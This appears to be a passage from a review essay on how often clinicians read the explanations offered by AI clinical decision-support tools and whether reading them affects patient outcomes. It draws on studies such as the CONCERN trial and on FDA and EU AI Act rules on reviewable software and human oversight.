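In the cost-benefit account, familiarity can lower p even for a good tool, because a user who knows how the tool behaves has less to learn from each explanation. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) draws on interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care. It concludes that explanations matter most while clinicians are deciding whether to trust a tool, and in complex or unfamiliar cases. They matter less once clinicians have seen the tool perform well, especially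 if the clinicians are experienced.

Six of the 14 interviewees said that the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient or decision is, but only two mentioned the clinician's level of experience. Eleven said that trust would come from repeated use, consistent performance and seeing what happened to patients. None of the 14 had used an AI-driven tool. They had seen only a desktop prototype that forecast when a patient would deteriorate, so they were predicting how their own habits would change.

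Rahman used that prototype to show the clinicians correct alerts with two sets of reasons, produced by different methods, that disagreed with each other. The clinicians were not very concerned as long as the alert itself was accurate, because they would examine the patient anyway. If a clinician will do the same thing whichever reasons appear, reading them has little value for the decision, though it could still save time by showing where to look first.

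Bahel and colleagues recorded something close to this loss of interest with an eye tracker. For a second group of students, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint. Students generally looked at it for 5 to 40 seconds the first few times, but for no more than about 5 seconds from the fourth time on. No click was needed, so the effort of clicking can't explain the drop. Parts of the text were the same every time, which left less to read. But only students who received many hints reached a fourth one, and they may have differed from the rest.

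Professional experience is different from familiarity with a tool, and it doesn't always reduce the use of explanations. *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* (2006) reports an experiment in which 146 insolvency professionals used a working expert system. Junior staff made more use of explanations offered while they were entering information, and partners and managers were more likely to open those that justified the system's recommendation afterwards. Senior staff may need less help with the task but have more reason to check the advice, since they know enough to find fault with it.

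### Trust from other sources

For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022), Schwartz, George and colleagues interviewed 17 nurses and prescribers who had worked with CONCERN for one to six months. Some didn't need detailed explanations because CONCERN's score was only one part of their assessment. A physician called it "an extra data point" and a reason to double-check. If a score only prompts a clinician to look at the patient again, the clinician can find the reasons at the bedside.

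Clinicians mostly judged CONCERN's accuracy by comparing its colour with their own impression of the patient. They trusted it more when the two agreed and less when they didn't, though some overlooked an occasional mismatch. One physician attributed a false yellow to staff documenting a lot for reasons unrelated to deterioration. Anyone who has learned that CONCERN follows nurses' record-keeping can work this out without opening the detail screen for that patient.

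Trust also came from other people. One physician said that a colleague's story of catching a deteriorating patient early would carry a lot of weight, and another said they would be more inclined to use the score after a peer-reviewed study of its effects. In Rahman's interviews, nine of the 14 clinicians wanted evidence that a tool worked in practice, and two mentioned endorsement by respected colleagues. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya were at first sceptical of an AI tool that advised them, but their trust grew with training, peer support and software improvements. Some of that training may itself have explained how the tool worked.

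These sources of trust can't fully replace an explanation. A validation study might show that 90 percent of a tool's warnings are correct, but it can't identify which new warnings are wrong. A good explanation sometimes can, for instance by showing that a score depends on a mistyped blood pressure. A clinician's own impression is a poor check when the clinician has missed the same thing as the tool.

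Several clinicians in the CONCERN interviews were not content with the colour alone and wanted to know which value had changed a patient's score, although the detail screen already showed what had contributed to it. Some understood the tool poorly, and a few were frustrated that nobody had taught them about it. The hospitals had introduced CONCERN during the COVID-19 pandemic, when there was little in-person training. For these clinicians, unopened details reflected poor training more than satisfaction. The interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, which may have discouraged blunter answers.

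### Telling "no time" from "no need"

Comparing open rates would help show whether people skip explanations because they don't need them or because they lack time. If they don't need them, they should open fewer as they get to know a tool, and more in difficult cases and when the advice conflicts with their own view, even when nobody is busy. If they lack time, open rates should rise in quiet hours for every kind of case in which the explanation could be useful.

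| Comparison | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| New and familiar users | Dutch doctors opened the stroke notification less each month | How busy they were |
| Easy and difficult cases | Swedish doctors reported opening details more often for severe alerts | Logged clicks, and a measure of difficulty rather than severity |
| Advice that agrees and advice that conflicts | Spillner and colleagues recorded about half the decision time when the AI agreed | Openings, and professionals at work |

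None of these patterns alone would show whether doctors skip explanations because they lack time or because they don't need them. A hurried doctor may open explanations only in surprising or difficult cases, just as a doctor who needs them only then would. A study would therefore have to combine these patterns with the comparison of busy and quiet hours.

Suppose doctors open 3 percent of explanations in quiet hours when the tool agrees with them and 30 percent when it disagrees. In busy hours, the figures fall to 2 and 10 percent. Lack of need would account for most of the unopened explanations when the tool agrees, because even doctors with time to spare leave 97 percent closed. Time pressure would matter mainly in disagreements, where it cuts openings by two-thirds. An average over all four situations would hide this difference between agreements and disagreements.

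Such a study needs a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the advice. Asking for a first answer, as Spillner and colleagues did, can alter the behaviour under study. Their participants were less likely to switch to the AI's answer the longer they had worked on their own. Tools that respond to an order avoid this problem, since the order already records the doctor's view.

### When users misjudge their need

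Someone who says "I didn't need it" about an explanation they haven't read is guessing. The student who expected the explanation to be useless because the hint was may have been right, but had no way of knowing. Some TREWS users who saw no need to study the system's reasoning were wrong about how it worked.

Familiarity can make people worse at judging whether they need an explanation. In the fairness dashboard study, Verheyden and colleagues found that prior knowledge of fairness metrics correlated with how well people felt they understood the tool (0.51), but only weakly with their test scores (0.20, which could be due to chance). If people decide whether to open an explanation by how well they feel they understand, those who know the vocabulary may skip explanations they need as much as anyone.

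Bahel and colleagues compared the 16 students who had the optional button with 20 whose explanation opened automatically. Ten students in the second group tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds and saw a message to reconsider, but seven of them closed it anyway. The second group still looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds in the first, and 14 of the 20 chose to open further pages. They also achieved about 70 percent of the possible improvement from a test before the session to one after it, compared with 20 percent for the students with the button.

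The gain in learning seems too large to accept without more evidence. The pages explained why the software had given a hint, not the algorithm that the test covered. Reading them could have persuaded students to follow the hints, but in the earlier and more varied group, students who opened explanations learned hardly more than students who were given none (49 versus 45 percent of the possible improvement). Two students in the button group who spent by far the longest on the later pages learned very little. The study needs to be repeated with more people.

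The 14 students who kept reading are better evidence that some people underestimate an explanation until they see part of it. But students whose explanations opened automatically tended to rate them as more distracting and confusing, though these differences could be due to chance. Since attention fell sharply after the first few hints, Bahel and colleagues suggest watching for that decline and then putting the explanation back behind a button. A hospital tool could likewise show its reasons to new users and switch to a link once they stop looking, but still show them when its advice is unusual.

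## Whether leaving explanations unread changes outcomes

An unread explanation does harm only if reading it would have led to a better decision. The trial of CONCERN, the early warning system with the coloured risk icon, shows that a tool can improve outcomes while its details go mostly unread. Rossetti and colleagues found that patients whose teams could see the icon had a 35.6 percent lower risk of dying in hospital, although staff opened the detail screen only about once for every 13 stays.

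### The CONCERN trial

The researchers randomly assigned 74 units at four hospitals in the northeastern United States, 37 to show the score and 37 to continue as usual. Both groups had the same hospital policies on responding to a deteriorating patient. The analysis covered 33,024 stays with the score and 27,869 without it.

Patients often moved between units that showed the score and units that didn't, so Rossetti and colleagues assigned each death or other event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. They also adjusted for differences in age, other illnesses and time in intensive care.

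| Outcome | Score shown | Usual care | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 181 | 265 | 0.644 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 |
| Average stay, in hours | 157.9 | 172.7 | 0.914 |

NEJM Journal Watch reports mortality of 0.55 percent with the score and 0.95 percent without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

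The table includes a death only if the patient had no other serious event first. If a patient went unexpectedly to intensive care and died there a week later, the table includes the transfer but not the death. Because more patients in the score group had such transfers, this rule could have hidden some deaths, but probably not enough to explain the result. At the usual-care rates, the score group would have had about 447 transfers and 314 deaths. It had 58 more transfers and 133 fewer deaths. Even if all 58 extra patients had died, more than half of the difference in deaths would remain.

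The effect of excluding patients with do-not-resuscitate orders is harder to assess. A red icon might prompt a team to discuss such an order sooner, and if the patient then died, the death would not be counted in the score group.

### What the detail screen may have added

The simplest explanation for the result is that the icon alone made someone look at a patient sooner, which led to earlier treatment. The extra transfers to intensive care fit this account.

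However, the trial compared usual care with the whole of CONCERN, including both the icon and the detail screen, so the effect of the icon alone is unknown. Rossetti and colleagues argue that displaying the factors behind a score may help nurses and prescribers agree, because prescribers tend to expect changes in vital signs, while nurses may notice subtler signs first.

Staff opened the details in at most about 8 percent of stays, but CONCERN prevented a death in only about 0.4 percent of them. If staff mainly opened the details for the sickest patients, they could have done so for every patient whose life the system saved. We therefore can't tell from the low open rate whether the detail screen was essential to preventing those deaths or made no difference.

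*Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* provides weak evidence that the details did not produce most of the system's benefit. If they had, one might expect staff to open them more often for patients who benefited more. The reduction in deaths was greater among patients whose main language was not English, but staff did not open the details significantly more often for them. However, each opening might help more when the patient and staff can't easily talk to each other.

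A trial could settle the question by comparing the icon alone with the icon and details together, but it would have to be very large. Suppose the icon alone reduces mortality from 0.95 to 0.65 percent, and the details reduce it further to 0.55 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the second reduction, researchers would need about 94,000 stays in each group, three times as many as in the actual trial. They would need even more to allow for similarities between patients on the same unit. A trial that measured how quickly teams respond to a red icon would probably need fewer patients, but it would provide weaker evidence about survival.

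### Where doctors look when the advice is unsafe

Researchers can deliberately give doctors bad advice in a simulation and see whether explanations help them reject it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues describe an experiment with 19 intensive care doctors who wore glasses that recorded where they looked. Each doctor assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart, and then prescribed fluids and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

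Next, a large screen displayed the doses recommended by a fictional AI, and the doctor could change the prescription. For two of the six patients, the recommended doses were dangerously high or low. The screen also showed four explanations, all visible without clicking, including the five most important inputs and the predicted effect of the doses on short-term mortality.

Doctors looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself.

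That may overstate the contrast. If 94 and 75 are averages per explanation, the four explanations together drew 76 of the 258 extra looks, or about 30 percent. Doctors would then have looked at the explanations about 25 percent more when the advice was unsafe, and at the rest of the screen about 45 percent more. The experiment had too few doctors to show whether the 25 percent increase was real, so it doesn't establish that they neglected the explanations.

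It also couldn't show whether a good explanation would have helped them. For a given patient, the explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they contained no specific clue to the error. The unsafe doses were also extreme enough for a doctor to reject immediately. Real tools can make less obvious mistakes, like the plausible but wrong doses in Scout's discharge summaries. An explanation can help more in those cases, but a doctor also has less reason to look at it.

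Doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 overall, but their ratings of each type didn't correlate with how much they looked at it. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that people study an explanation, though the ratings may still be right, since a clear chart may need only a glance.

### Explanations for estimates of fetal age

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured whether explanations made clinicians more accurate. Nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They worked in three stages, at least a day apart, with more help each time.

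The explanations compared parts of the image with parts of images from the model's training data. In effect, an explanation might be that a fetus was probably about 30 weeks old because this part of its head looked like that of another 30-week fetus.

| What clinicians saw | Average error |
|---|---|
| Image only | 23.5 days |
| Image and the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| Image, estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |

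The model's estimates clearly helped, but the further gain with explanations was small enough to be due to chance. Six clinicians improved with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6 days. The average gain across the ten was 1.4 days, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of about 1.7 days to a gain of about 4.5, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit.

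The study also can't prove that the explanations caused the losses. Clinicians' accuracy would probably have varied between sessions anyway, and no group repeated the task without explanations for comparison. All ten clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the gains. But those who found the explanations more helpful tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.74), which suggests the differences between clinicians weren't all random.

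One clinician, whose error rose by 4.4 days, wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped revealing the algorithm's estimates. That choice hurt their accuracy, because the model's average error was only 9.4 days. Another said that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation they needed. That was sensible in this task, because someone who copied every estimate without reading anything would have been more accurate than the average clinician who had the explanations.

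Explanations could improve on copying the estimates only by helping clinicians recognise which ones were wrong. That may have been unusually hard here, since sonographers normally calculate fetal age from measurements and had no training in judging it by eye. They also spent only slightly longer per image with explanations (19.6 seconds) than without (17.2 seconds), and the difference could be due to chance.

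### Agreement with advice on treating sepsis

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), a study of sepsis treatment, found that explanations changed clinicians' opinions of the AI's advice more clearly than their decisions. In the study, 24 intensive care clinicians talked through four real patients' records and decided whether to start, stop or change fluids and vasopressors. They made the first decision without AI and the second with a written recommendation. For the third, they also saw a chart of the measurements that had most influenced the model, and for the fourth, a chart comparing five possible treatments.

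Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the chart of measurements than when they saw only the text. Yet they fully agreed with its advice about 42 percent of the time in all three versions. When they hadn't seen the advice, their decisions still matched it 33 percent of the time. Each percentage comes from 24 decisions, so the difference is about two decisions. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the charts.

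Some clinicians used the charts even though the agreement rate didn't change, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. One clinician intended to start a vasopressor but chose fluids after seeing the comparison of treatments. Another went against the advice because of the chart of measurements.

Full agreement is also a crude measure because people can accept only part of a recommendation. Twelve of the 24 clinicians did this, for example by following the advice on fluids but not vasopressors, or by postponing one of the treatments. Seven clinicians never let the AI affect their decisions.

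Sivaraman and colleagues couldn't count correct decisions because nobody knows the best treatment for these patients. They chose cases in which the AI disagreed with what most clinicians had done, so more agreement with the AI could have been good or bad for the patients.

Eleven clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside. One said that if the AI disagreed with them about fluids, they would raise the patient's legs and do an ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. A doctor who does this can find out that the advice is wrong without reading any explanation.

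### Errors that an explanation can expose

A bedside examination can miss some mistakes, such as a dose based on a slightly wrong weight in the record. A doctor who opens an explanation that lists the weight could catch that error. Some Dutch doctors could report that the stroke-prevention tool had missed a patient's warfarin only because they had opened the pop-up.

In the check that Nagendran and colleagues describe, a user who receives unsafe advice is supposed to look at the explanation, notice that it is flawed or fails to justify the advice, and reject the advice. The clinician in the sepsis study who went against the AI came close to doing this. The chart emphasized a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product the kidneys remove, and the clinician couldn't see why that called for fluids rather than a vasopressor.

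The model sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended a treatment for each group. The chart showed only why this patient belonged to a particular group, not why the model recommended that group's treatment. The clinician had found a real gap between the explanation and the advice. But the best treatment was unknown, so nobody can say whether the clinician avoided a mistake or turned down good advice.

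Other experiments suggest that people often miss the flaw or don't act on it. In one that Nagendran and colleagues cite, advice had more influence on non-clinicians when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no apparent difference. Participants may have taken the presence of any explanation as a sign that the advice was sound. In another experiment, explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor advice about antidepressants. Nicolson and colleagues report that explanations of incorrect predictions made the clinicians' treatment choices worse.

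In a hypothetical example, a tool makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 300 are wrong, and doctors catch 200 of the errors without the explanations. The explanations reveal 40 of the remaining 100, and doctors who read them notice half of those. Doctors would then catch 20 more errors by reading every explanation, but an average of one more by reading a random 5 percent.

But suppose that reading every explanation also leads doctors to reject one in 200 of the 9,700 correct recommendations, or about 49. Reading is still worthwhile if following bad advice does at least two and a half times as much harm as rejecting good advice. Clearer explanations might help doctors catch more errors and reject less good advice, so the value of reading depends heavily on the quality of the explanations.

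Doctors don't open explanations at random. If they open the 5 percent that accompany the most suspicious advice, they could catch far more than 5 percent of the errors that explanations reveal. They would still miss errors that look normal, because nothing prompts them to check. The injuries linked to inappropriate overrides are a reason to take missed warnings seriously, but the injury records don't show how many a doctor could have prevented by reading the alert's reason.

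### The US exemption for reviewable software

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts clinical software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that the software must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

In its nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on January 29, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the law. For the criterion on independent review, it recommends that developers identify the tool's inputs and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. They can put this information in the software or in its labelling, so some of it may not be on the screen the doctor uses to decide. The output itself should include relevant facts about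 the patient and flag any missing data.

The FDA also advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the most relevant information first and making more detail available as appropriate. A short reason on the alert with a link to more detail would fit this advice.

The criterion requires only that professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test usability, but it sets no minimum open rate or reading time. In one example, about a tool that suggests treatments for kidney failure, the agency expects the professional to have enough time and training to understand the guidelines behind the suggestions. A tool could apparently meet the criterion even if hardly anyone opened its explanation panel.

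The FDA lists drug interaction alerts among the functions that can qualify for the exemption, and says they should link directly to a trusted, up-to-date source such as the official drug labels. The link lets clinicians check an alert, but they typically close interaction alerts after about 8 seconds, so few are likely to follow the link during an appointment.

### Decisions too urgent for a review

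The FDA does consider what professionals are likely to do when decisions are urgent. It says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision doesn't meet the criterion on independent review, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to examine the basis for its recommendation. It also says that people rely too much on automated suggestions when they must act urgently. The timers in Swaroop and colleagues' larger alien experiment had a similar effect.

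The FDA's 2022 guidance already denied the exemption to software for time-critical decisions, according to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022). It did so under the criterion that software must support professionals or offer them recommendations. In 2026, the FDA moved the limit to the criterion on independent review but kept its overall approach, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

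The move ties the limit more closely to the wording of the law, which mentions independent review but not urgency. BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports that in 2022 the regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson objected that the FDA was adding a test Congress hadn't written. The new version gives a reason for the test, which is that the right to review the basis for a recommendation does little for someone who has no time to use it.

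Covington notes that the FDA left open which decisions count as time-critical, though the guidance gives some examples. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from ordinary medical information, but it would regulate the same tool if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. CONCERN also predicts deterioration over 24 hours. The developer of a tool regulated as a device may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it.

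The distinction deals only with lack of time. If doctors choosing a long-term treatment skip the panel because they expect to learn nothing from it, the tool can still qualify for the exemption, even though they haven't reviewed the basis for its recommendation.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Nicolson and colleagues quote its requirement that overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. They read this as a preference for explainable AI and object that it assumes explanations improve oversight, when some clinicians in their study did worse with explanations.

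The quoted wording gives interpretation tools only as an example, so training or clear information about a model's error rate might also meet the duty by helping people interpret its output correctly. Results from ten clinicians doing an unfamiliar task are weak evidence that explanations harm oversight in general. Nicolson and colleagues argue more convincingly that regulators should test both the algorithm's accuracy and how different users perform with an explanation.

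Even a successful test of that kind would show only what people can do when they are shown the explanation. In the final stage of Nicolson's study, the clinicians saw an explanation with every image. A hospital could train all its staff to interpret a risk score correctly with the panel open, then find from its usage logs that they rarely open it on the wards.
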